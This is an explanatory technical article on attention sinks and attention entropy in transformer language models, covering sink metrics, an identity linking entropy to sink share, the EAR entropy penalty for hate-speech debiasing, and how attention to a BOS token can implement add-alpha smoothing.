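# Attention sinks and attention entropy: what they reveal about a transformer's learned biases

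## What sink share and attention entropy measure

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and builds up a representation of each token by drawing in information from other tokens. It does this through attention, which produces, for every token, a set of weights over the tokens in the text. Researchers have long plotted these weights to see what a model has learned about language. In many parts of the network, most of the weight goes to one token, called an attention sink, that carries almost no meaning and is usually the first in the text.

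The sink share is the fraction of attention that goes to the sink, and attention entropy measures how widely the attention spreads. Researchers disagree about what one can infer from these same calculations. Some read low entropy as a sign that the model has over-learned certain words, while others take the sink share as a measure of what the model predicts before it has any evidence. A high share might also indicate that part of the network is idle or that there is a limit on how far information mixes between tokens, or it might reflect little more than how engineers built and trained the model.

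### How a head computes attention weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most models still use. Each token enters a layer of the network as a vector, a list of numbers. The layer contains several attention heads, which are parallel units that each compute their own weights. A head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of coordinates in a key. The result is a score for the pair. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

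$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes each token's weights sum to one. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Saying that token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ means only that the weight $a_{ij}$ is large.

Suppose a token can attend to four tokens, and the scores are 1.95 for the first and 0 for the others. The exponentials are about 7, 1, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Adding the same number to all four scores would not change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The weights always sum to one, even if none of the four tokens is relevant.

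Models that generate text learn by predicting the next token, so no token may attend to the tokens that follow it. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The second token can therefore attend to two tokens and the hundredth to a hundred, but the first can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly one.

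### Marker tokens and first tokens

Many models add fixed special tokens, which stand for no word, to every input. Text-generating models usually put one called BOS, for "beginning of sequence", in front of the text. BERT, a Google language model designed for classifying and analysing text (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), uses two. [CLS] comes at the start of every input, and the network's final vector at that position serves as a summary for classification. [SEP] separates one passage from another. BERT has no causal mask, so each token can attend to the whole input, including later tokens.

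*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink only if it attracts exceptionally high attention and carries little information. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the one relevant word, that word is not a sink. Markers are the most common sinks, but a marker must still meet both conditions. The survey's list of sinks also includes the opening tokens of a text, strong delimiters, words with little meaning and, in models that process images, patches of plain background.

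The first token can be a sink even when it is an ordinary word, partly because of how developers prepare training text. They commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin with any token, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out. Some model families, such as Qwen and Pythia, do not put a BOS at the front in any case. Whatever the first token is, every later token can attend to it, and it can attend only to itself. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the second fact is enough for a network to distinguish it from other tokens. The attention output at the first position is that token's own value vector, while the output at any other position is an average over several tokens and tends to be shorter. The following layers amplify this difference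 until, after two transformer blocks, the first position holds a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is.

### Sink share and the sink metric

For one token in one head, the sink share $s$ is the attention weight from that token to the sink. Papers more often report averages of it. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran a version of BERT with 144 heads on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and averaged each head's attention to each type of token. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. The passages were mostly 128 tokens long and contained [SEP] twice, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64. Xiao and colleagues later introduced the phrase "attention sink" in work on models that process endless streams of text.

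Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads, and Gu and colleagues wanted a single number for the whole network. Their sink metric has two steps. For each head they average the weight that token $k$ receives from every token able to attend to it, in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}$$

They then calculate the proportion of heads, over all layers, in which $\alpha_k$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. They mostly apply this to the first token, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. If a head spread its attention evenly under the causal mask, the first token would get weight 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third and so on, for an average of 0.074 over 64 tokens. The threshold is about four times that. Gu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose the best threshold, and chose 0.3 because it is strict without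 being very sensitive to the length of the text.

On ordinary text, the metric was 77% for GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 99% for LLaMA3-8B, one of Meta's openly released models. The second figure means that the first token's average share of attention is above 0.3 in 99% of heads, not that the token receives 99% of the attention. Its share in any of those heads could be 0.31 or 0.95.

The average sink share differs from the fraction of heads that form strong sinks, though the two are easy to confuse. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that in Meta's Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to BOS and 80% of heads form strong sinks. Neither figure implies the other. If 80% of heads pass a threshold of 0.3, the average sink share could be anywhere from roughly 0.24, if those heads barely pass and the rest give the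 sink almost no attention, to 0.86, if those heads give it all their attention and the rest fall just below the threshold.

Su and colleagues describe a different criterion, which counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all the tokens in the text exceeds the average total by a large factor, for which they cite a value of 1,000. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total received is always 1. Taken literally, the rule requires a sink to receive a total of more than 1,000, which is impossible in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. It would find no sinks in any model on the 64-token texts of Gu and colleagues. A claim that a model "has sinks" should therefore include the criterion used.

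To test how much the BOS marker itself matters, Peng and colleagues removed it from the input and measured the sink at the new first token.

| Model | With BOS | Without BOS | With BOS, first two layers left out | Without BOS, first two layers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 95.39% | 95.35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.32% | 79.49% | 91.53% | 90.85% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 87.91% | 1.92% |

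In the Llama models, the loss is confined to the first two layers. After that, an ordinary word in first place draws attention in nearly as many heads as BOS did. In Mistral, the sink almost disappears. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's training, in which each token could attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens. On their account, BOS soon fell outside that window, so the model never came to rely on position. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two model families that also differ in other ways. It also fits poorly with a measurement by Gu and colleagues, who found a sink metric of 75% for the first token in a Mistral 7B model on strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

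### Attention entropy

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how spread out a set of weights is. For one token in one head, with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ on the $n$ tokens it can attend to,

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \ln a_j$$

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. $H$ is zero when all the weight is on one token and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when the weight is spread evenly. The exponential of the entropy is often easier to picture, because it is the number of tokens over which an even spread would have the same entropy. Clark and colleagues found an average entropy of 3.89 nats for the attention from [CLS] in BERT's last layer, which corresponds to an even spread over about 49 tokens. They thought this very broad attention made sense because the final vector for [CLS] has to summarise the whole input.

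The maximum grows with the number of visible tokens, so a token late in a text can have a higher entropy than an early one merely because it has more places to put its weight. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, correct for this by dividing by the maximum:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\ln n}$$

The normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1. It is undefined for the first token under a causal mask, because $n = 1$ makes both the numerator and the denominator zero. Li and colleagues also average the weights of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy, which generally gives a different number from averaging each head's entropy.

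Attention entropy is calculated from a head's weights over tokens already in the text, whereas the model's uncertainty about the next word is the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Li and colleagues compared the two across 97,995 tokens that a model had written while solving reasoning problems and found a weak negative correlation of −0.19. A head can concentrate on two earlier words or spread its attention widely whether or not the model is sure of the next word.

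### What entropy leaves out

Sink share and entropy come from the same weights, and an exact identity connects them. Let the sink have weight $s$. The other tokens share the remaining $1 - s$, so one can write each of their weights as $(1-s)\,b_j$, where the $b_j$ sum to one. These $b_j$ are the weights that remain if one deletes the sink and rescales. Putting them into the definition of entropy gives

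$$H = -s \ln s - \sum_j (1-s)\,b_j \left[\ln(1-s) + \ln b_j\right]$$

Since the $b_j$ sum to one, the first logarithm in the bracket contributes $-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$. The second contributes $1-s$ times the entropy of the $b_j$. Hence

$$H = h(s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

Here $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy without the sink. The term $h(s)$ depends only on how the weight divides between the sink and all other tokens, and is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. The second term measures how widely the weight spreads over the remaining tokens, scaled by the total weight they receive.

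Take a marker and three words, and three ways in which a head might divide its attention among them:

| Marker | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Sink share | Entropy | Entropy without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.940 | 1.099 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.940 | 0.684 |
| 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.698 | 0.291 |

With 0.70 on the marker and 0.10 on each of the three words, $h(0.70)$ is 0.611 and the entropy without the sink is $\ln 3 = 1.099$, so the total entropy is $0.611 + 0.30 \times 1.099 = 0.940$ nats. If the marker and the first word swap weights, the entropy is still 0.940, because $H$ depends only on the sizes of the weights. Dividing by $\ln 4$ gives 0.678 in both cases. Entropy alone therefore does not show whether a head attends mostly to the marker or to a word, which is the distinction needed to study what a model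 learned about particular words.

The sink share also misses something, since it doesn't measure how a head divides its remaining attention among the words. If the head still gives 0.70 to the marker but gives 0.28 to the first word and 0.01 to each of the others, the sink share stays the same, while the entropy falls to 0.698 because the head now clearly favors one word.

In large models, the sink can dominate the entropy. If a head gives the sink a share of 0.8 in a text of 1,000 tokens, $H$ must lie between 0.50 and 1.88 nats, however the head distributes the rest of its attention. An even spread over all the tokens would give the maximum of 6.91 nats, so the head's normalised entropy cannot exceed 0.27. Someone sorting heads by entropy would classify this one as "focused", even if it spread its remaining attention evenly over the other 999 tokens.

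Differentiating the identity with $H_{\text{rest}}$ held fixed shows that the entropy $H$ rises with the sink share $s$ until $s = 1/(1 + e^{H_{\text{rest}}})$ and then falls. If all of a head's remaining weight is on one word, the turning point is one half. Shifting attention from that word to the marker therefore raises the entropy at first and then lowers it, so we can't tell from a change in entropy alone which way the attention moved during training.

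The obvious remedy is to report the sink share $s$ together with $H_{\text{rest}}$, the entropy of the remaining attention rescaled to sum to 1. When $s$ is very high, though, $H_{\text{rest}}$ describes weights that were almost zero before rescaling. At $s = 0.99$, for example, the rescaling multiplies them by 100. For BERT, where [CLS] and [SEP] can both be sinks, the same derivation works with $s$ as their combined share and an added term $s\,H_{\text{sink}}$, where $H_{\text{sink}}$ is the entropy of the split between them.

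### Three senses of "bias"

Research on sinks uses the word "bias" in three senses. In the engineering sense, a bias is a fixed vector or score that a network adds regardless of the input. Gu and colleagues use this sense when they describe the first token as acting like a "key bias". In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key points in a direction that gives it a high score with almost any query, while its value vector is small. The token therefore acts almost like a fixed term in the softmax denominator and adds very little to the output.

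In the statistical sense, a bias is a learned prior, which is what a model predicts from the statistics of its training data before the context gives evidence. One way to build a prior into a prediction is to add imaginary observations, called pseudo-counts, to the real ones. Suppose a phrase has appeared three times in a text, followed twice by A, once by B and never by C. The raw counts give C a probability of zero. Adding one pseudo-count for each letter makes the counts 3, 2 and 1, so C gets a probability of one sixth. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that a small transformer can use attention to BOS to add such pseudo-counts.

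In the everyday sense, a bias is a fault. A dataset bias, for example, is a misleading association that a model learns from its training data. If a hate-speech detector's training examples mention a social group mostly in abusive posts, the detector may treat the group's name as a sign of abuse and flag harmless posts that contain it.

One kind of bias can be present without the others. In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, the model applies a learned prior through a constant bias, and for one kind of data they study, the resulting prediction is the best possible, so it isn't misleading. A constant bias can also exist without a prior if the sink's value vector is close to zero and adds nothing to the prediction. Dataset bias is less closely related to either, because it concerns particular words. BOS is the same token in a harmless post and an abusive one, so inferring prejudice in the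 training data from a high sink share requires a separate argument.

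## The view that low entropy exposes over-learned words

One attempt at such an argument looks at how particular words attend, rather than at the sink. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that a certain word determines the answer. That word may stop drawing on the sentence around it, so its attention narrows to a few tokens and its entropy falls. If so, the words with the lowest entropy would be the ones the model has over-learned, and they could be found without guessing them in advance.

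### Entropy in machine translation

Researchers first measured attention entropy in translation systems, where each word of the translation attends to the words of the source sentence. In the Chinese-to-English experiments of *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), entropy was generally lower for rarer words.

Ghader and Monz (2017) asked in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* whether widely spread attention was an error or served a purpose. They trained two German-to-English systems, built from recurrent networks rather than transformers, on 4.2 million sentence pairs. They then compared the systems' attention with links that people had made by hand between each English word and its German counterpart in 508 sentences. Nouns had some of the lowest entropies, and 68% of their attention went to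 the German words they translated. Verbs had higher entropies, and only 49% of their attention went to their German counterparts, with part of the rest going to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects. Yet the better of the two systems predicted verbs more accurately than nouns.

Low entropy in this setting means that a word has one clear counterpart, and high entropy means that its translation depends on several words. Neither is a fault, and nothing in the results links low entropy to over-learning. Researchers proposed that link five years later, when they applied the measure to transformers that detect hate speech.

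### How the entropy penalty works

Some hate-speech detectors react to the names of social groups. Most remedies need a list of these identity terms, which is always incomplete. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) proposed EAR, which needs no list. It penalizes low attention entropy while BERT learns to classify posts.

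In each layer, EAR first averages the attention weights over the $N$ heads and then applies a second softmax to the averages:

$$\bar a_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N} a^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\bar a_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(\bar a_{il})}$$

The entropy of token $i$ in layer $\ell$ is $H_i^{\ell} = -\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$. EAR averages it over the $n$ tokens of the post, sums over the layers, and subtracts the result from the ordinary classification loss $\mathcal{L}_C$:

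$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \alpha \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i^{\ell}$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, so it rewards high entropy. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward, and Attanasio and colleagues used 0.01. They left padding, the filler that brings short texts to a standard length, out of the entropy calculation but included [CLS] and [SEP], both as tokens that attend and as tokens that receive attention. Since [SEP] receives more than half of all attention in some of BERT's layers, the entropy term discourages the sink as well as narrow attention to words.

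The second softmax is an odd step because the averaged weights already sum to one. Since they all lie between 0 and 1, the exponential also makes them nearly equal. If a token in a 30-token post puts all its attention, in every head, on a single token, its ordinary entropy is zero. After the second softmax, the token it attends to has a weight of 0.086, each of the others has 0.032, and the entropy is 3.371 nats, just below the maximum of $\ln 30 = 3.401$.

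If the training code followed the published formula, the penalty was therefore weak. Changing attention from fully concentrated to fully even in all twelve layers would lower the loss by less than 0.004, whereas a detector that assigns every text a 50% probability of being hateful has a classification loss of 0.69. The penalty would matter more late in training, once the classification loss is close to zero.

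### Results on three hate-speech corpora

Attanasio and colleagues tested EAR on English and Italian datasets of misogynous posts and on MLMA, a corpus of English tweets that attack many different groups. Each dataset has between 4,000 and 5,100 training posts. To measure bias, they put identity terms into fixed templates such as "I hate all ..." and "I love all ...", so that each term appears equally often in hateful and harmless contexts.

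The main bias measure is the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random hateful sentence a higher score than a random harmless one. It is shown as a percentage, where 50 is chance. The subgroup AUC compares hateful and harmless sentences that contain the same identity term. The BPSN AUC compares harmless sentences containing the term with hateful sentences containing other terms, so a low value means the term itself raises the detector's score. For real posts, the table gives the weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall over both classes.

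The baselines included plain BERT, earlier systems that add harmless examples or reweight the training data, and SOC (Kennedy et al., 2020), which reduces the influence of identity terms from a list.

| Corpus | Model | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | Weighted F1, real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | BERT | 70.97 | 66.62 | 69.60 |
| | BERT with SOC | 78.11 | 76.60 | 57.39 |
| | BERT with EAR | 80.08 | 75.18 | 70.90 |
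| Misogyny, Italian | BERT | 47.30 | 47.54 | 81.57 |
| | BERT with SOC, translated list | 45.54 | 45.88 | 80.28 |
| | BERT with EAR | 48.59 | 48.65 | 83.29 |
| MLMA | BERT | 69.38 | 67.12 | 64.70 |
| | BERT with SOC | 56.15 | 55.58 | 76.49 |
| | BERT with EAR | 74.31 | 71.25 | 83.05 |

The English misogyny corpus provides the best evidence for the method. EAR raised the subgroup AUC by nine points and improved it for all twelve identity terms, without reducing performance on real posts. EAR also avoids SOC's dependence on a word list. When Attanasio and colleagues deleted "woman" and "women" from SOC's list, its subgroup AUC fell from 78.11 to 68.58, below that of plain BERT.

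The other two corpora support it less well. In Italian, every AUC in the table is below 50, so none of these detectors could tell the hateful templates from the harmless ones, and a gain of one point means little. In MLMA, 88% of the test posts are hateful, and a detector that called every post hateful would have a weighted F1 of about 82. The rise from 64.70 to 83.05 may therefore come from the detector calling more posts hateful. On MLMA's balanced artificial sentences, the weighted F1 fell from 50.24 to 40.09, which fits that explanation. The five-point gain in AUC is better evidence, because AUC doesn't depend on the detector's threshold for answering "hateful".

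Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT with EAR for 20 epochs (passes through the data), a number they chose by search along with $\alpha$, but they stopped training plain BERT once its loss on held-out posts had failed to improve for five epochs. Some of the gain could come from the longer training.

### The words with the lowest entropy

Attanasio and colleagues also used the same measure to inspect a detector. They fine-tuned BERT without the penalty, ran it on the posts it was trained on, and averaged each word's entropy over all its occurrences. For each corpus, they listed the ten words with the lowest averages, excluding words that occur in 1% of posts or fewer.

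The English misogyny list includes "girls", "shut", "stupid" and "trying", and the rest are sexual insults and swear words. The Italian list includes "pezzo" (piece), "bella" (beautiful) and "zitta" (shut up). The MLMA list is mostly racist and homophobic slurs, but also includes "shut" and "okay". Attanasio and colleagues note that many of these words are strongly tied to the hateful class (96% for "shut"). They conclude that the more one-sided a word's use, the narrower the context BERT uses to represent it.

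Of the 30 words, only "girls" is among the identity terms in the matching bias test. Most of the others are abusive in themselves, though "okay" and "trying" are hard to explain. A detector that relies on a slur will usually be right. It goes wrong when people use such words in song lyrics or in jokes between friends, and Attanasio and colleagues show several such posts that only the EAR model classified correctly. A strong tie to the hateful class is also not always informative. One racial slur from MLMA has a figure of 92%, but 88% of all posts in that corpus are hateful.

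The listed words are also fairly rare, appearing on average in 4.7% of posts, compared with 32.5% for the most frequent words. Attanasio and colleagues take this as a sign that one-sided use, rather than frequency, lowers the entropy. But in the 2015 translation experiments, rarity alone was associated with lower entropy. Separating the two effects would require comparing one-sided words with neutral words of the same frequency.

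A more serious problem is the length of the posts. With the second softmax, the lowest possible entropy in a 30-token post is 3.371 nats, while the highest possible in a 29-token post is $\ln 29 = 3.367$. Every token in the longer post therefore has a higher entropy than any token in the shorter one, wherever the attention goes. The same holds at every length. The gap between the minimum for $n$ tokens and the maximum for $n-1$ is

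$$\ln(1+x) - \frac{x}{1+x}, \qquad x = \frac{e}{n-1}$$

and this is positive for every $x > 0$. If the published formula produced the lists, they rank words mainly by the length of the posts in which they occur, and words from short insults would come out on top even if BERT had learned nothing peculiar about them. Without the second softmax the effect is weaker, but it doesn't disappear, because the maximum entropy still grows with length.

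Attanasio and colleagues warn against reading the lists as complete or absolute, and offer them as a starting point for finding problems in a dataset or model.

### Does low entropy mean over-learning?

Fine-tuning could narrow a word's attention if the word occurs almost exclusively in hateful posts. The classifier reads only the final vector of [CLS], so the model can reduce its loss by carrying the word's identity there intact. Vectors from neighbouring words would blur that signal, so training would favour heads in which the word attends mostly to itself. The paper illustrates this with a made-up example in which the word "Girl" puts most of its attention on itself.

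A shortcut could work through this mechanism but does not need it. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads to the vector a token already has, so a word keeps much of its identity wherever it attends. A shortcut does require information about the word to reach [CLS], directly or through other tokens. The lists rank words by the attention they give, not the attention they receive. A word that attends broadly could still decide the answer if [CLS] attends to little else.

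Low attention entropy doesn't show that a word lacks context. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) compared a translation transformer with a version that had no encoder, the part that mixes information between source words. The full model had lower attention entropy. The suggested reason is that the encoder had already put context into each word's vector, so the model didn't have to gather it from many places. The vectors in BERT's upper layers also contain information from the rest of the sentence.

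Entropy also does not show which token receives the attention. Suppose a word in a 30-token post gives 0.8 of its attention to one token and spreads the rest evenly. Its ordinary entropy is 1.17 nats, whether the favoured token is the word itself, a neighbour or [SEP]. Only attention to the word itself fits the illustration with "Girl". The identity from the previous section, which splits entropy into a sink part and a remainder, helps distinguish these cases. If [SEP] gets the 0.8, the entropy without the sink is 3.37 nats, the highest possible, and the word is not focused on any other word. If the word itself or a neighbour gets it, the entropy without the sink is 1.14 nats. Distinguishing those two cases also requires the weight from the word to itself.

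Attanasio and colleagues report only the total entropy, not which tokens receive the attention, but there are reasons to suspect neighbouring words and marker tokens such as [SEP]. A word in a fixed phrase plausibly attends to its partner. "Shut" usually comes before "up", and the MLMA list contains both halves of a taunt against Chinese people. Markers are suspect because the average over heads is narrow only when many heads favour the same token. Twelve heads that each focused on a different word would produce a broad average. In the middle and upper layers of BERT, the token that heads most often favour together is [SEP].

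The improvement under EAR does not settle the question, because the penalty moves attention away from [SEP], neighbours and the words themselves, and broadens the attention of [CLS], all at once. A better test would apply the penalty only to entropy calculated without the sink, or only to [CLS], and see which version reduces bias.

### Replies to hate speech

In *Weigh Your Own Words*, Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to text generation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write counter-narratives, which are replies that answer a hateful post with reasons and facts. Such models often produce vague replies that would fit any post, and Bonaldi and colleagues suspected that the models attended too much to a few words. In 200 pairs of posts and replies, the average attention entropy of a reply correlated at 0.42 with human ratings of its specificity.

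The correlation is moderate, and length could explain part of it, because longer replies tend to have higher average entropy and more room for detail. GPT-2 models also put much of their attention on the first token, so differences in entropy may partly reflect differences in how much attention that token gets.

Bonaldi and colleagues then compared EAR with a second penalty, KLAR, which pulls attention towards a target pattern. The target gives a fixed share of the attention to words on a list, such as the name of the group under attack and the stereotypes about it, and spreads the rest evenly. The researchers generated replies with both contrastive search and beam search. Human judges rated the replies' specificity from 1 to 5, both for groups in the training data and for groups held out of it.

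| Groups in the test | Search procedure | No penalty | KLAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Contrastive | 2.621 | 2.471 | 2.454 |
| Seen in training | Beam | 2.600 | 2.522 | 2.617 |
| Held out | Contrastive | 2.183 | 2.254 | 2.262 |
| Held out | Beam | 2.100 | 2.129 | 2.286 |

For familiar groups, EAR made the replies less specific in one case and hardly changed their specificity in the other. For new groups, it raised specificity by 0.08 and 0.19 points, which agrees with the claim that it reduces dependence on the training data. EAR also made the replies more repetitive in all four comparisons. KLAR's results count against the simple version of the theory. KLAR is designed to direct attention to the identity terms that a model is supposed to over-learn, but it also raised specificity for new groups, by less than EAR did.

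### Later tests of the penalty

*Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) found that either raising or lowering attention entropy could improve fairness, depending on the model and the task. This contradicts the claim that higher entropy is fairer. If low entropy were a reliable sign of over-learned words, lowering it further should not help.

More recent work on attention supervision supports the same conclusion. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one BERT head so that [CLS] attends to the words human annotators had marked as the reason for a hateful or offensive label. Compared with published figures for plain BERT, the BPSN AUC rose slightly, from 70.9 to 71.8, while the subgroup AUC fell from 76.2 to 71.4. A third measure, which is low when a detector misses abusive posts that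 mention a group, rose from 75.7 to 83.5. The study did not test EAR, and its results are mixed, but they suggest that which words receive attention matters more than how many words share it.

EAR remains in use, and *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness methods, includes it. The closest thing to a replication is in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025). They wrote their own implementation and applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on two large collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. To measure bias, they replaced the words for one group with those for another and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. Two models, two ways of choosing the training data and three kinds of bias (race, gender and religion) gave twelve comparisons per collection.

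On Jigsaw, the entropy penalty reduced this bias in six of the twelve comparisons. On Civil Comments it did so in only two, the worst result of any method tested. In one BERT model trained on all three kinds of bias, the average change for race rose from 3.99 to 4.98 percentage points. Some results on other measures were better. For BERT models trained on Civil Comments about gender, the gap between groups in the rate of missed toxic comments narrowed from 11.98 to 7.11. A simpler method, which adds training examples with the group words swapped, reduced the first measure of bias in every comparison, though it often widened the gaps between groups.

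Wang and colleagues also tried penalising attention to identity words, which was among the stronger methods for BERT. The comparison with EAR is uneven because they tuned the strength of this penalty for fairness, and the penalty needs the word list that EAR was meant to replace. For Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, the only standard debiasing methods they used were changes to the prompt, not to training, so whether the entropy penalty would reduce bias in such models remains open.

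## The view that the marker's share measures a learned prior

The entropy penalty is meant to reduce attention to a marker, but D'Angelo and colleagues studied a task in which a transformer can use that attention to make the best possible prediction. In that task, the share of attention on BOS can equal the weight the prediction gives to a learned prior. Someone who knew the task could then calculate the strength of the prior from the attention weights.

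### Predicting from a few observations

D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains of order $k = 2$, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the two tokens before it. Their vocabulary of five tokens gives 25 possible pairs, each with its own next-token probabilities. They drew new probabilities for every sequence, so a model could not memorise them in training and had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

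The obvious estimate comes from counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current pair. In a sequence of 64 tokens, a pair occurs only two or three times on average, so these counts are unreliable.

A model can do better if it has learned what such probabilities usually look like. In the simpler version of the task, the probabilities for each pair come from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. In its symmetric form, a single number $\alpha$ controls its shape. At $\alpha = 1$, every set of probabilities is equally likely. If $\alpha$ is well below 1, most sets heavily favour a few tokens, and if it is well above 1, most sets are nearly even.

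Suppose the current pair has occurred $N$ times before, and token $m$ followed it $N_m$ times. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(m) = \frac{N_m + \alpha}{N + \alpha V}$$

No other predictor that sees only the sequence has a lower expected loss. Statisticians call the formula add-alpha smoothing, because it adds a pseudo-count of $\alpha$ to every token's real count. For $N \geq 1$, one can also write it as a weighted average:

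$$p(m) = s \cdot \frac{1}{V} + (1-s)\cdot\frac{N_m}{N}, \qquad s = \frac{\alpha V}{\alpha V + N}$$

Before any evidence, the best guess is an even spread over the vocabulary. The prediction mixes this prior with the frequencies observed so far, and $s$ is the weight on the prior.

### How attention to BOS adds pseudo-counts

A circuit called an induction head can do the counting. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a text contains A followed by B, then A again later, and the circuit predicts B. A head in the first of the circuit's two layers copies each token's identity into the next token's vector, so B's vector records that B came after A. A head in the second layer can then match the current A against that record and retrieve B.

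D'Angelo and colleagues extend this to contexts of $k$ tokens. Their first layer has $k$ heads, which copy the tokens one place back, two places back and so on. A single head in the second layer compares the last $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens that preceded each earlier position. Each matching token raises that position's score by $\beta$. Each position's value vector has a 1 in the coordinate for its own token and zeros elsewhere, so the weighted sum of the value vectors is already a probability distribution over the next token.

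BOS needs separate treatment. Its score is a constant $\kappa$, whatever the text, and its value vector has $1/V$ in every coordinate. Let $n_r$ be the number of earlier positions where exactly $r$ of the $k$ context tokens agree, and $n_r(m)$ the number of those that hold token $m$. If each agreeing token counts equally, Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the output of the circuit as

$$p(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/V + \sum_{r=0}^{k} e^{r\beta}\, n_r(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{r=0}^{k} e^{r\beta}\, n_r}$$

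Each earlier position adds to the count for its token, with a weight that grows exponentially with the number of agreeing tokens. BOS adds a pseudo-count of $e^{\kappa}/V$ for every token, regardless of the text.

To get add-alpha smoothing exactly, set $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha V)$, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{k\beta}$, and let $\beta$ grow. An exact match then counts as 1. A position with only $r < k$ agreeing tokens counts as $e^{-(k-r)\beta}$, which shrinks to zero. BOS counts as $\alpha V$, spread evenly over the vocabulary. The denominator becomes $\alpha V + N$, where $N$ is the number of exact matches, and the attention weight on BOS is its part of that total:

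$$s = \frac{\alpha V}{\alpha V + N}$$

This is the same $s$ as in the weighted average, so the sink share is the weight on the prior. In the earlier example with A, B and C, $\alpha V = 3$ and $N = 3$, so BOS receives half the attention and each match receives a sixth. C gets its probability of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$ from BOS alone.

### Recovering the prior from the share

With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the formula gives these shares:

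| Exact matches so far | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 45 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the prior is worth five observations. It has half of the total weight after five matches and a tenth after 45. The model's prior is the same in both cases, so we can't infer it from the share without knowing the number of matches. A share of about 0.5 could mean a weak prior and five matches or a strong prior and 45.

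Solving the formula for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{N}{V}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A share of 0.5 after 5 matches and a share of 0.1 after 45 both give $\alpha = 0.5$, as they should. Before the first match, the share is 1 for any prior, and the equation has no solution. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors when the share is very high. Misreading a share of 0.50 as 0.51 raises the estimate of $\alpha$ by 4%, but misreading 0.98 as 0.99 doubles it.

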